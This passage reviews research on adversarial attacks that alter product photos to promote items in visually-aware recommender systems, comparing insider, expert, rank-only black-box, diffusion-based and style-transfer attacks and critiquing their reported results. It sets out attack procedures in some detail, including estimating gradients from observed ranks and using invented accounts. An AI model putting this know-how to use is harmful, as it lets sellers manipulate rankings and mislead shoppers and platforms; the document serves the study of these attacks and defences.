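TAaMR lowered the hit rate in seven of twelve cases, which fits the argument that changing an image's class does not necessarily improve the item's rank. Liu and Larson conclude that their attacks are a greater threat than TAaMR. This is clearly true of the insider attack, but the better version of TAaMR beat the expert attack in three of the six columns. The comparison on DVBPR is also uneven, because Liu and Larson computed the TAaMR images on AlexNet, which is not the network DVBPR uses.

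The test does not replicate the original experiment either. Merra's slides on his doctoral work, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, list TAaMR among training-time attacks, whereas Liu and Larson altered photos after training. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) found that TAaMR raised average scores on Amazon Men by 2.6 to 11.7 points across its undefended settings. But a higher average score does not guarantee more places in the top five.

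### Does a visible perturbation matter?

Liu and Larson defend their use of strong perturbations by arguing that large shops have too many products, and replace them too quickly, for staff to check every photo. An expert who knows what to look for could spot the noise, but there may be no such person checking. Chen and colleagues reply that the images are so distorted that users would easily notice, which makes the attack impractical. They also find that the attack's effect is unstable.

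A perturbation can get past a moderation team that never opens the file and still put off shoppers who see the product. Liu and Larson accept that shoppers might avoid poor-looking photos, in which case attackers would have to use weaker perturbations. They did not measure clicks or purchases, so their hit rates show how often a product would appear, not how often it would sell. An expert attacker faces a trade-off, because the perturbations faint enough for shoppers to overlook were the least effective.

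The text describes ε as the limit on the whole perturbation, but the printed algorithm limits the change in each round and then adds it to the image from the previous round, so the total could exceed ε. The algorithm's notation may just be loose.

Wang and colleagues found that visible edits to videos withstood simulated upload processing better than pixel-level changes did. An attack on pixels with full knowledge of the model put new videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of target users, but that share was 0.6% after the researchers simulated a video platform's compression, rescaling and cropping. After the same processing, visible edits still raised the share from 1.5% to 15.2%. Product photos may be processed less heavily than videos, and Liu and Larson found that ordinary image compression did not reliably stop their attacks.

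### Freezing the photo

Freezing a product's photo once the product begins to collect interactions would stop a seller from gathering genuine interactions and then swapping in an altered image. It would not stop the attacker Anelli and colleagues imagine, who can replace files on the server.

The rule does not stop a merchant from listing a new product with an altered photo, and freezing that photo keeps the perturbation in place. The early exposure may bring real clicks, which can later lead the behaviour-based first stage to select the product without special treatment. The problem is greatest on sites like Tradesy, where a large part of the stock is always new. A merchant might also get around the rule by deleting an old listing and uploading the product again, unless the shop recognises it.

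Liu and Larson mention an earlier proposal, from research on fake profiles, to obtain ratings for new items from a trusted source. This would shorten the period in which an item's rank depends almost entirely on its photo, but it would require paying someone to rate each product. Liu (2025), in *Perspectives on Adversarial Machine Learning in Intelligent Information Systems*, advises system owners to reconsider whether they need outside data at all. This advice is hard for a second-hand marketplace to follow, since the sellers' photos are often the only evidence of what a new listing looks like.

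## Promoting a product by observing only the ranked list

Liu and Larson's insider needed the shop's trained model, and their expert attacker could only imitate a popular product and hope that its success carried over. A merchant can also experiment by changing a photo slightly, uploading it and checking whether the product moves up the list. Cohen and colleagues showed how to estimate a gradient from such experiments. Their attacker does not know the recommender's parameters or design and, in the harder versions of the attack, sees only the order in which products appear, not their scores.

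### Splitting the gradient in two

Similar attacks on image classifiers already existed. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes how to estimate gradients from a classifier's outputs, and one version uses only a sorted list of the most likely labels. But these methods search among pixel values, and Cohen and colleagues estimate that even the efficient ones need tens of thousands of requests, each of which would mean uploading another photo to a shop.

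They reduced the number by exploiting a common design: many visually-aware recommenders, like VBPR, take their image features from a fixed public network, such as the image classifier ResNet. Let p be the photo, f the 2,048 features that ResNet computes from it, and s the product's score for a given user. The chain rule of calculus then splits the gradient:

∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p

∂f/∂p is how the features change with each pixel value. It depends only on ResNet, so an attacker with a downloaded copy can compute it by backpropagation. ∂s/∂f is how the score changes with each feature. The attacker has to estimate it because it depends on the unknown part of the recommender. But it contains only 2,048 numbers, compared with the 150,528 pixel values in a typical photo.

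### Estimating the unknown part

It is practically impossible to estimate ∂s/∂f by raising one feature at a time and recording the change in score, because every pixel affects all the features and pixel values must be whole numbers. Standard gradient estimation methods have the same problem, since they need variants arranged around f in a particular pattern, such as symmetric pairs.

The method of Cohen and colleagues works with any set of variants. The attacker makes copies of the photo with slight random changes to the pixels and runs each through ResNet at home to find the change in features, Δf. Then the attacker uploads each copy and notes the change in score, Δs. If x stands for the unknown ∂s/∂f, each upload gives one linear equation:

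Δf · x = Δs

With 2,048 variants, the equations almost always have exactly one solution. With fewer variants, they have infinitely many solutions, and the attacker chooses the one with the smallest length.

Suppose there are only three features and the true x is (3, −1, 2). One variant raises the first feature by 0.1, which raises the score by 0.3. Another raises the second and third features by 0.1 each, which raises the score by 0.1. The attacker can conclude that the first entry of x is 3 and that the other two add up to 1. The smallest solution splits that 1 equally, giving (3, 0.5, 0.5). This estimate has the wrong sign for the second feature but points in roughly the right direction.

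The attacker multiplies the estimated gradient by ∂f/∂p, moves every pixel value by one unit in the direction that should raise the score, and repeats the process with new variants of the altered photo. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues also ran a white-box version, which takes the same steps with the true gradient.

The main test used only 32 variants per step. If the feature changes pointed in random directions, 32 of them would capture on average 1/64 of the squared length of the true x, and the angle between the estimate and the truth would be about 83 degrees. Even an estimate this poor can be useful, because a small bias in the right direction adds up over many pixels. The real estimates are probably better, since random pixel changes mostly move the features that pixels can easily influence, and those are the ones the attack can use.

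More variants per step helped only up to a point. With 2,048 variants, the attack on ranks did not raise the hit rate at all. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the exact solution fits one particular set of variants but not others, while the smallest solution to fewer equations is less extreme. In VBPR, measurement errors must also contribute, because the score is a weighted sum of the image features and 2,048 exact scores would give the exact weights. Ranks only approximate the scores, and solving a large system of equations can greatly magnify small errors.

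### Using ranks in place of scores

Shops rarely show the scores behind a list. Cohen and colleagues replace the score of variant k with a number calculated from its rank rₖ in a catalogue of N products:

sₖ = 1 − rₖ/N

In a catalogue of 455,412 products, a variant that lifts the product from 100,000th to 99,000th place raises this number from 0.7804 to 0.7826. It does not matter if the true scores are on a different scale. The equations use only differences between scores, so a constant added to every score drops out. Multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the length of x but not its direction, and the update uses only the signs of x's entries.

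The formula assumes that equal differences in rank mean equal differences in score. This is false for a whole catalogue, where many products have middling scores and few have very high ones. Cohen and colleagues argue that the assumption is close enough for a set of nearly identical photos, whose scores all lie within a very small range. In their comparison, the formula worked better than a version that assumed a bell curve and used the true spread of the scores, which a real attacker would not know.

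Ranks are likely to be most informative in the middle of the catalogue, where scores are so close together that a tiny change can move a product past hundreds of others. Near the top, scores are further apart, so a slight change may not affect the rank.

### When only the top of the list is visible

Most shops do not let users scroll through the whole catalogue, so an attacker cannot measure the promoted product's rank if it is too far down to appear. Cohen and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only the top 1% of the ranking, about 4,550 products in their clothing data.

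The attacker begins with an account that copies the target user's history, then creates a substitute with the same history plus one extra item. The extra item has to resemble the promoted product closely enough to bring it into view. Finding and using this item takes two more accounts:

1. An account whose history contains only the promoted product. The attacker picks the extra item from the top of this account's recommendations.
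2. An account whose history contains only the extra item. Adding the item to the substitute's history is usually not enough, so the attacker first runs several steps of the attack on this account, until the promoted product shows up in the substitute's list.

The attacker can now estimate a gradient for the substitute, but the extra item distorts it. If the target has n items in their history, the correction is

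gradient for target = [(n + 1) · gradient for substitute − gradient for extra item] / n

The correction is approximate because VBPR learns a taste vector for each user. It would be exact if a user's gradient were the average of the gradients for the items in their history. Users in the clothing data have about eight recorded interactions on average, so the extra item typically makes up about a ninth of the substitute's history. Once the product appears in the target's own list, the attacker drops the substitute and works with the copied account.

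### Results for one known user

Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of Amazon data. Clothing, which includes shoes and jewellery, has 127,055 users and 455,412 products. Electronics has 176,607 users and 224,852 products. They trained VBPR and DeepStyle, a related recommender that also takes account of product categories, on each set. For each combination, they picked 100 random pairs of a user and a product and tried to get the product into that user's top 20. These are the resulting values of HR@20:

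| What the attacker sees | VBPR, Clothing | DeepStyle, Clothing | VBPR, Electronics | DeepStyle, Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Scores | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| All ranks | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Top 1% of ranks | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A random clothing product would be in the top 20 for about one user in 23,000. Using only ranks, the attack on VBPR put the product in the top 20 for more than half of the targets, and in first place for 41% of them. Hiding the scores therefore gives a shop almost no protection. With 100 pairs, a hit rate near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the small differences between attacks using scores and attacks using ranks may be chance.

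When the attacker could see only the top 1% of the ranked list, the success rate on Clothing fell by more than half. In three of the four columns, this attack had the same hit rate for first place as for the top 20. It seems that once a product entered the visible part of the list, it went on to reach first place, and that otherwise the attacker had no rank to guide the changes.

Products that already suited the user rose faster and succeeded more often. But even products that started below 100,000th place reached the top for the large majority of targets within 20 steps, with only the ranks visible and 64 variants tried per step.

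### Electronics

Adding images raised VBPR's AUC by 23% on Clothing (from 0.64 to 0.79) but by only 2% on Electronics (from 0.83 to 0.85). The attack on Electronics still succeeded for 27% of targets when the attacker could see scores or ranks, and for 60% with full knowledge. A shop can therefore be vulnerable through its images even if they add little accuracy. The gain in AUC measures how much genuine photos help to predict what people buy. The attack depends on how far the visual part of the score can rise, and a perturbation can produce combinations of features that no genuine photo has.

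Oddly, on Electronics, the attacker who saw only the top 1% of ranks reached 0.50 against VBPR, while the attacker who saw all of them reached 0.27. This gap is too large to be chance. The restricted attack also put the product first slightly more often than the white-box attack did (0.47 compared with 0.45). Against DeepStyle on the same data, the restricted attack did worse than the one with all the ranks, as expected.

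Cohen and colleagues do not explain this. More information cannot make an attacker weaker, because someone who sees the whole list can ignore most of it and use the restricted method. The 0.27 is therefore not the best that an attacker with all the ranks could do. Going through other accounts may have helped, either because it added steps or because an account with a single, similar item gives a clearer signal about which features to change. The experiment may also contain an error. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 0.50 is weak evidence that hiding most of the list makes electronics shops more vulnerable, but it does suggest that hiding it is an unreliable defence.

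### The cost in uploads and visible noise

For the results in the table, each attempt to promote one product to one user took 640 uploads, with 32 variants in each of 20 steps. Since 53% of attempts succeeded, that is about 1,200 uploads for each user reached. The white-box attack requires only one upload, the finished photo.

An attacker can use fewer uploads by accepting a larger change to the photo. With 64 variants per step, the attack on ranks reached a hit rate of about 0.5 after 8 steps, or 512 uploads. With 16 variants per step, it took 15 steps to reach the same rate, but only 240 uploads. Using fewer variants changes the photo more because the estimates are worse and the attack needs more steps to make up for them.

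Cohen and colleagues set a limit of 20 steps, beyond which the noise became visible. At that limit, the average SSIM was 0.942. Each step changes a pixel value by at most one unit, so 20 steps can change it by up to 20, somewhat more than the 16 that Kurakin and colleagues allowed in their later experiments. No outside viewers rated the photos.

An attack on VBPR may need even fewer than 240 uploads. VBPR's score is a weighted sum of the features, so x is the same for every photo and at every step. An attacker who guessed this could combine the measurements from all the steps, or reuse them to promote another product to the same user. Cohen and colleagues start afresh at each step, so their method also suits recommenders whose scores are not weighted sums.

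### Gaining thousands of places without reaching the top

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues tried two ways of using a bestseller's photo to promote a product. One replaced the product's photo with that of the most popular product in its category, which anyone would notice. The other blended the bestseller's photo into the original at a strength of 1% to 10%. Both methods raised the product's score in every configuration and moved it up by thousands of places on average, but the hit rate stayed very close to zero.

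In a catalogue of 455,412 products, the top 20 places are about 0.004% of the list. A product that climbs from 200,000th to 195,000th place has overtaken 5,000 competitors, but still nobody sees it. An attack can therefore improve the average rank and still be worthless to a merchant.

Wang and colleagues report both measures for new short videos. With a ranker based on CLIP image and text features, visible edits to the cover and title lifted a video by 34.3 percentile points, about a third of the catalogue. The share of target users who had it in their top 500 rose from 1.1% to 17.0%. With a ranker that also learned from behaviour, the average rise was 19.3 points, and the share rose from 1.7% to 7.9%.

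As with Liu and Larson's expert attack, making a product look like a bestseller did not give it the bestseller's sales record. The gradient points towards whatever appearance the visual part of the model scores highest, whether or not any existing product looks like that.

### One user, a segment or everyone

In the tests so far, the attacker knew everything the target had bought. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such an attack could work as personal advertising or reach an opinion leader. But a roughly even chance of reaching one customer would not justify hundreds of uploads for most merchants, so the researchers also tried two broader attacks. Both used VBPR on Clothing with 64 variants per step, or 1,280 uploads over 20 steps.

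An attacker who wants to reach a segment of users needs to know only one item they have all bought, such as a particular shoe. The attacker opens an account with just that item in its history and runs the attack on that account. In the tests, this item was a random product from the same category as the promoted one. The attack succeeded less often than it did for a fully known user, but more often than for the general population.

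To promote the product to all users, the attacker picks 200 random products and opens 200 accounts, each with one of these products. The first version of this attack went through the accounts in turn and changed the photo by one step for each. It failed because a step that raised the product's score for one account lowered it for many others. In VBPR, the gradient includes the user's taste vector, so the gradients for users with opposite tastes push the photo in opposite directions.

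The researchers then targeted one account at each step instead of all of them. Before each step, they sorted the accounts by how highly each ranked the product and chose the one a quarter of the way down. This concentrates the effort on people the product has a realistic chance of winning over. Sorting requires checking the product's position for all 200 accounts at every step, but no further photo uploads.

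With only the top 1% of ranks visible, the general attack put the average product in the top 20 for around 1.6% of a sample of 1,000 users. If the sample is representative, that is about 2,000 people across the whole user base, all reached with a single photo and no information about them. The 23% for known users is the chance of reaching one chosen person, so the general attack is much better for a merchant who wants sales.

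Liu and Larson's insider attack reached 27% of users on VBPR, but the new product competed with only about 1,000 others in that test, whereas here it competed with the entire catalogue.

### Testing the assumptions

The attack depends on knowing which image network the shop uses, and Cohen and colleagues always gave the attacker the right one. They did not test a wrong guess, or a shop that had adjusted a public network to its own products. In either case, the attacker would calculate the wrong feature changes, and the estimated gradient would probably be much less useful. Against DVBPR, whose image network is private, the attacker could not calculate these changes.

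The assumption is more plausible for a small shop that uses standard software. It may also hold for some music services, since several audio encoders are public. Cohen and colleagues note that the method applies to any continuous input and suggest audio for future work. A musician would upload slightly different versions of a song rather than of a photo.

After each upload, the attacker needs to see right away a new rank that reflects only the new photo. In the experiment, the recommender stayed fixed and answered at once. If a shop recalculated image features once a day, 640 uploads to one listing would take 21 months. A merchant could shorten this to 20 days by listing the product 32 times and testing all the variants of a step in parallel, but duplicate listings are easy to notice. Meanwhile, competitors' products would come and go, and the shop might retrain its model. Either change can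 move a product by more places than a faint perturbation does.

Even the restricted attacker sees the exact position of thousands of products. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) had much less information when they attacked a live service, the image search of the Chinese retailer JD. The search returned 50 products at a time, without scores, and allowed each user 500 searches a day. They altered the photo that a shopper searches with rather than a product's own photo, so they could see the effect of each change immediately.

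The aim was to rearrange the top results into an order chosen in advance. With 100 searches per attempt and changes of at most one unit per pixel value, the attack put about 59% of the pairs among ten products in the intended order, up from 50%. For 25 products, the figure was 52%. Ranks from a short list can therefore guide an attack on a real system, but the effect was small. A merchant promoting an obscure product would have a harder task, because the product would not start on the list.

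In a two-stage recommender like the one Liu and Larson tested, a new product has no rank to observe unless the platform adds it to the candidates.

Chen and colleagues object that the attack needs a stand-in for every target user, and that merchants are unlikely to know a customer's whole history. This is a fair criticism of the attack on one known user, which produced the highest hit rates, but it does not apply to the attack on the general population, where the attacker invents all the accounts. Copying an account has another problem, which the paper does not discuss. VBPR learns each user's taste vector in training, so a copy has no vector until the shop updates its model, and that vector may differ somewhat from the original's.

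The invented accounts also make the attack closer to shilling than it first appears. Most of them only observe and do not vote for the promoted product, but the restricted attack uses one account whose entire history is that product. If the shop counts only purchases, the attacker also has to buy the items that fill these histories. A system that searches for fake profiles could also notice two hundred new accounts with one purchase each, all looking up the same obscure product.

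An attacker may not need to query the shop at all. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker 200 queries with exact results for 500 sample users, and concede that real creators rarely have such access. When they instead chose the edits on a stand-in model and never queried the target, the video still rose by 24.0 percentile points. Those edits were visible, and may carry over between models more easily than faint noise does. *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also does not assume that the attacker knows the image network. But its attacker needs the interaction histories of some of the shop's real users, which an ordinary merchant would find harder to get than a public copy of ResNet.

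## Promotional images made with diffusion models and style transfer

The attacks of Liu and Larson and of Cohen and colleagues add noise to a product photo, and strong noise is visible on a plain background. Since 2023, several groups have tried to avoid this by redrawing the photo with a generative network so that the change looks like part of the picture.

### How a diffusion model rebuilds a photo

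A diffusion model is a network that creates images by removing noise. During training, its developers mix a clean photo x₀ with random noise δ:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · δ

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so the photo gradually disappears into the noise. The network learns to predict the noise δ from xₜ. To create a new image, the user starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Starting from a lightly noised photo instead produces a picture that closely resembles the photo but has new fine detail.

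Rebuilding a photo with a diffusion model can hide a perturbation because the network has learned what clean photos look like. It tends to smooth away grain on a white background, while changes that resemble fabric texture or shading may survive. But the denoising can also weaken the perturbation, and Chen and colleagues list image reconstruction among the possible defences. A successful attack has to leave changes in the rebuilt photo that still move its features in the intended direction.

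### IPDGI: copying a popular product of the same kind

Chen and colleagues call their method IPDGI, short for Item Promotion by Diffusion Generated Images. The attacker knows the recommender's image network but not its other parameters. The method also requires a collection of the shop's photos and some measure of each product's popularity. It has five steps:

1. Compute the features of all the photos and group them with k-means, a standard method for dividing points into clusters.
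2. Find the cluster that contains the product to be promoted, and take the most popular product in it as the hook item.
3. Start with random noise ε and adjust it so that the features of x₀ + ε move closer to those of the hook item's photo. The default is 30 rounds with a perturbation budget of 16.
4. Add ε to the diffusion model's own noise, so that the noised photo is √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · (δ + ε).
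5. Remove the noise with a public diffusion model, by default in 15 steps, while pulling the picture back towards the original photo.

Liu and Larson's expert attack used one pair of jeans as the hook for every product on Amazon. An image of a shampoo bottle needs a much smaller change to resemble another bottle than to resemble jeans, so choosing a hook from the same cluster should make the changes less visible. However, the most popular product in a cluster may be much less popular than the shop's bestseller.

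In step 4, the factor √(1 − ᾱₜ) shrinks the perturbation along with the noise. If 1 − ᾱₜ is 0.01, the factor is 0.1, and a change of 16 grey levels enters the photo as a change of 1.6. Heavier noise would let in more of the perturbation but also destroy more of the original photo. This may be one reason for the small gains reported below.

For the pull in step 5, the attacker changes the average result of each denoising step from μ(xₜ) to

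μ(xₜ) − ξσₜ² ∇‖x₀ − xₜ‖

where σₜ² is the variance of the noise at that step and ξ sets the strength of the pull. Chen and colleagues print the term with a plus sign, which would push the picture away from the original. This is probably a misprint. However, they also report that a stronger pull went with higher exposure, and that exposure and image distortion followed very similar trends. A term that worked as intended should have reduced the distortion.

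### Small gains on Amazon Beauty and Baby

Chen and colleagues tested IPDGI on two Amazon datasets, Beauty (8,787 users and 1,480 products) and Baby (6,158 users and 1,009 products). They promoted products with fewer than 20 interactions, 112 in Beauty and only six in Baby. They had already removed every product with fewer than ten interactions, so the promoted products were unpopular rather than new.

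They attacked VBPR, DVBPR and AMR, the variant of VBPR with adversarial training. According to the paper, they ranked all the products for each user, not just a sample. The table shows the exposure rate before and after the attack:

| Data and recommender | ER@5 | ER@10 | ER@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, VBPR | 0.0095 → 0.0149 | 0.0270 → 0.0273 | 0.0670 → 0.0674 |
| Beauty, DVBPR | 0.0153 → 0.0171 | 0.0313 → 0.0336 | 0.0639 → 0.0667 |
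| Beauty, AMR | 0.0183 → 0.0187 | 0.0312 → 0.0317 | 0.0651 → 0.0657 |
| Baby, VBPR | 0.0180 → 0.0187 | 0.0327 → 0.0330 | 0.0677 → 0.0697 |
| Baby, DVBPR | 0.0170 → 0.0180 | 0.0338 → 0.0348 | 0.0661 → 0.0696 |
| Baby, AMR | 0.0157 → 0.0165 | 0.0317 → 0.0333 | 0.0710 → 0.0723 |

The exposure rate rose in all 18 comparisons, but the median increase was only about 3.4%. The largest increase was 57%, in ER@5 for VBPR on Beauty, which put an average product in the top five of about 131 users instead of 83. The number of users with the product in their top ten rose only from about 237 to 240, so the attack mostly moved products up a few places in top-ten lists that already included them.

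One reason may be that these products already had a sales record, which counts in VBPR and AMR but not in DVBPR. With DVBPR, the gains on Beauty were steadier but still small, with exposure rising by 12%, 7% and 4% at the three list lengths.

The starting values are puzzlingly high. If all 1,480 products appeared equally often, each would have an ER@20 of 20/1,480, or 0.0135. The 112 unpopular products averaged 0.067 before the attack, so they would have filled an average of 7.5 of the 20 places on each list, although they make up less than 8% of the catalogue.

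The recommendation accuracy scores are also oddly close to chance. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with NDCG@K, which gives a user's held-back product 1/log₂(rank + 1) points if it is in the top K and none otherwise. Before the attack, VBPR scored 0.0306, 0.0468 and 0.0715 on Beauty for K of 5, 10 and 20, while randomly ordering 100 products would give 0.0295, 0.0454 and 0.0704. Both oddities could be explained if each list held about 100 products and the recommenders ordered them little better than chance. This contradicts the paper's description, and there may be another explanation, but it makes it uncertain whether the exposure rates would hold for a full catalogue.

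Chen and colleagues ran Liu and Larson's expert attack for comparison, and it changed exposure by between −11% and +1%. It had done much better in Liu and Larson's own test with VBPR on Amazon menswear. Chen and colleagues blame the failure on unsuitable hook items and heavy distortion, but differences in products and sales records between the two tests may matter as much.

The results for different settings suggest that chance plays a large part. Raising the budget from 16 to 256 made the pictures steadily worse, but exposure was lower at 128 than at 32 or 64. Optimisation worked best with 20 and 100 rounds, with no steady trend. Chen and colleagues report no margins of error, and these differences are about what one would expect if the method's effect were small compared with random variation.

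### What the image quality scores measure

Chen and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the image counterpart of the Fréchet audio distance. It runs two sets of images through Inception, an image classification network, and compares the averages and covariances of their features:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Two identical sets score 0. IPDGI scored 14.25 on Beauty and 22.54 on Baby, compared with 114.55 and 265.48 for the expert attack. Chen and colleagues' sample images also show much clearer damage from the expert attack. But they gave the expert attack a budget of 32 and IPDGI 16, so part of the difference comes from the settings.

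FID also compares whole sets of images rather than each photo with its original, so a set of altered photos could score well even if individual products had changed. It needs thousands of images to be reliable, but the score for Baby presumably comes from just six products. FID relies on a neural network, and adversarial noise can shift the network's features more than a person would notice. The expert attack's images may therefore look better to shoppers than their high FID scores suggest. Chen and colleagues did not ask any viewers to judge the images.

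### Keeping the change on the product

*SC-DAG* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) changes three parts of this approach. It uses the photo's contours to separate its meaningful regions and concentrates the perturbation in those regions. This should help with the noise that Cohen and colleagues noticed on plain backgrounds, although it leaves less of the photo for the attack to alter.

They also run the diffusion process in a latent space, a compressed version of the image that a decoder network can turn back into a picture. Changing one number there alters a whole patch of the photo coherently, whereas a single changed pixel may look like a speck. They choose the hook item by weighing popularity against similarity, so the attack isn't limited to the most popular product in a single cluster.

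Lin and colleagues report that their method promotes items better than earlier methods against several recommenders, with little effect on overall accuracy. They call it "visual shilling", although it involves no fake user profiles.

### SPAF: borrowing the style of popular products

Style transfer gives one picture the look of another while keeping its subject. A common method runs both pictures through an image network, whose layers contain maps of where various colours, textures and shapes occur. The arrangement within each map describes the content, and the map's mean and spread across the whole picture describe the style. To transfer the style, the program rescales each map f of the first picture to match the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same map in the second:

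f′ = σ₂ · (f − μ₁)/σ₁ + μ₂

A decoder network then turns the rescaled maps back into a picture. A perturbation budget is a poor measure of how visible such a change is, because warming the colours of a photo can shift most of its pixels by far more than 16 levels and still leave it looking natural.

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* used this idea against image classifiers. The attack searches for small changes in style, such as more vivid colours or sharper outlines, that make a classifier mislabel the image. The altered images looked more natural than those from earlier attacks that put no limit on pixel changes.

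In 2024, Shiyi Yang and four colleagues applied the idea to recommenders with an attack called SPAF. According to Ling and colleagues, SPAF applies the style of popular items to the image of the promoted product, and the resulting images can also work on recommenders other than the one used to make them. SPAF includes a component called StyleBPR, which, judging by its name, is a stand-in recommender trained on styles. Training the decoder on each shop's data took about 18 hours on one high-end consumer graphics card.

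SPAF copies the hook's look but not the object, so a photo of a jacket can take on the colours and lighting of a bestselling coat. But shoppers choose partly by colour. If the photo shows a different shade from the real jacket, the seller may gain exposure and then face returns.

Images made in this way may also depend too heavily on the stand-in model. Luo, Wang and colleagues found this problem in attacks on classifiers, where style transfer made the images look more natural but fitted them too closely to the model the attacker had used. They propose searching for changes that still work when that model's response shifts slightly.

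### AUV-Fusion: starting from purchase histories

IPDGI and SPAF both imitate popular products. Ling and colleagues instead try to infer users' tastes from their purchase histories and alter the product photo to match. Their attacker does not know the recommender or its image network, but has the histories of 10% of the users (about 3,400 people in the Amazon menswear data) and photos of the products in those histories. The interactions in this dataset were originally product ratings, so a patient merchant might be able to collect some histories from a shop that displays reviews with user names.

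The attacker starts by giving each user a vector with two parts. The behavioural part comes from LightGCN, which repeatedly replaces each user's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for the products they bought, and each product's vector with a weighted sum of its buyers' vectors. Users with overlapping purchases therefore end up with similar vectors. For the visual part, the attacker links each product to those that look most like it, blends their image features, and combines the results over the user's purchases.

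A small network then turns the user vectors into a perturbation δ of 4 × 28 × 28 = 3,136 numbers, to match the latent space of the diffusion model. The attacker compresses the photo into that space, adds random noise, and then adds η · δ, where η sets the strength of the perturbation. The attacker then removes the noise in 50 steps, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

The attacker trains the small network to reduce

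λ₁ · (CLIP difference) + λ₂ · (1 − SSIM) − λ₃ · cos(f(new photo), user vector)

CLIP is a public network that describes what a picture shows, and f is a ready-made image network. The first two terms keep the new photo similar to the original in meaning and structure. The last term moves the new photo's features closer to the users' tastes, and the λ values set the balance between the terms.

In AUV-Fusion's formulas, the perturbation δ depends only on the users, so it would be the same for every product, and the resulting pictures would differ only because the original photos do. The method also adds δ at only one point in the process. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* that this suits diffusion models poorly, because deviations build up over the later steps and can make the picture look less like a natural image.

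### The missing row for unaltered photos

Ling and colleagues promoted the ten products with the fewest interactions in each of the two data sets that Liu and Larson had used, Amazon Men and Tradesy. They also used Liu and Larson's published code and a similar two-stage recommender. These are the hit rates (HR@5) on Amazon Men:

| Attack | VBPR | DVBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attack | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
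| Insider attack | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0037 |
| SPAF | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0049 |
| AUV-Fusion | 0.0205 | 0.0011 | 0.0095 |

If the first stage again picked about 1,000 candidates, a product would reach a user's top five by chance with a probability of 0.005. AUV-Fusion reached four times that rate with VBPR, which puts an average product in the top five for about 700 users, and almost twice that rate with AMR. With DVBPR, all four attacks stayed well below chance. On Tradesy, AUV-Fusion was below chance with all three recommenders, at 0.0035, 0.0020 and 0.0020.

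In the table, AUV-Fusion appears 17 times as effective as the insider attack against VBPR. But the insider attack reached 0.2678 in Liu and Larson's own test, which used the same recommender and shopping data. That is more than 200 times the rate Ling and colleagues report for it, and 13 times the rate they report for AUV-Fusion. Even the unaltered photos in Liu and Larson's test, which were of different products, reached 0.0017, higher than the insider attack's rate in the table.

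Ling and colleagues probably computed the insider attack on a stand-in model, because their test assumes an attacker without access to the shop's own. Another result also suggests this. When they prepared the images with Tradesy data and tested them on Amazon, the insider attack scored 0.0013, slightly more than in the main test. If the attack in the main test had used Amazon's trained model, switching to Tradesy data should have removed most of its effect.

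The paper gives no hit rates for the unaltered photos of the ten products, so readers can use the table to rank the attacks but not to tell how much any of them raised a product's exposure. With DVBPR, AUV-Fusion's 0.0011 is about the same as the 0.0010 that Liu and Larson measured for their unaltered photos, so AUV-Fusion may have had no effect there.

### How much comes from rebuilding the photo

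As a control, Ling and colleagues set η to zero, so that the diffusion model rebuilt the photo without the perturbation. The hit rate with VBPR on Amazon was 0.0082, which is above chance and 40% of the full attack's 0.0205.

This leaves two possible explanations. The ten products may have had unusually high hit rates from the start, or rebuilding a product's photo may itself raise the product's rank. The second seems more likely, because the expert attack scored only 0.0002 with the same products. If they had started at 0.0082, that attack would have cut their exposure by a factor of about 40. Compressing a photo and redrawing its detail changes its features, and VBPR may rank the product higher as a result. If so, a merchant who tidies up photos with an ordinary image generator could gain exposure without attempting an attack.

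The hit rate also varied much more for the rebuilt photos, with a standard deviation of 0.0032 compared with 0.00002 for the full attack. A strong perturbation shared by all the products might explain the difference if it outweighed the random noise of the diffusion process, but Ling and colleagues do not test this.

Chen and colleagues had run a similar control on the Beauty dataset. Full IPDGI gave higher exposure than rebuilding the photos without a perturbation, but a version that skipped clustering and used the shop's most popular product as the hook sometimes gave lower exposure than rebuilding alone.

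The purchase histories seem to matter less than Ling and colleagues suggest. Without the term that aligns the photo with users' tastes, the hit rate fell to 0.0108, with a standard deviation of 0.0029. But the histories did not have to come from the shop under attack. With histories only from Tradesy, AUV-Fusion still reached 0.0188 on Amazon, 92% of its rate with Amazon histories. With histories only from Amazon, it reached 0.0035 on Tradesy, no worse than with Tradesy's own. Both data sets consist largely of fashion, so the attack may pick up a general taste in clothes. It may also exploit a weakness of VBPR that is largely unrelated to taste.

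It is also unclear whether the attacker, who is assumed not to know the recommender's image network, actually used a different one. Ling and colleagues give ResNet as an example of both the network a recommender might use and the attacker's ready-made one. If the experiment used the same network for both, the attacker effectively had the right one by chance. This would fit the results in the table, where AUV-Fusion did worst against DVBPR, which trains its own network.

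### Whether viewers can pick out the original

Ling and colleagues also tested the images on people. After five practice trials, 100 volunteers saw 50 pairs of photos, 25 from each shop, for five seconds per pair. Each pair contained an original and an altered version, and the volunteers had to say which was the original. People who cannot tell the two apart choose each version about half the time, a score of 0.5. Ling and colleagues report that AUV-Fusion's images scored closer to 0.5 than those from the insider attack, the expert attack and SPAF.

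This is better evidence than FID or SSIM, and as with music, a side-by-side comparison is stricter than real use. But the five-second limit is lenient. Ling and colleagues chose it to match a typical look at a product, and someone about to buy a jacket may zoom in and look for much longer.

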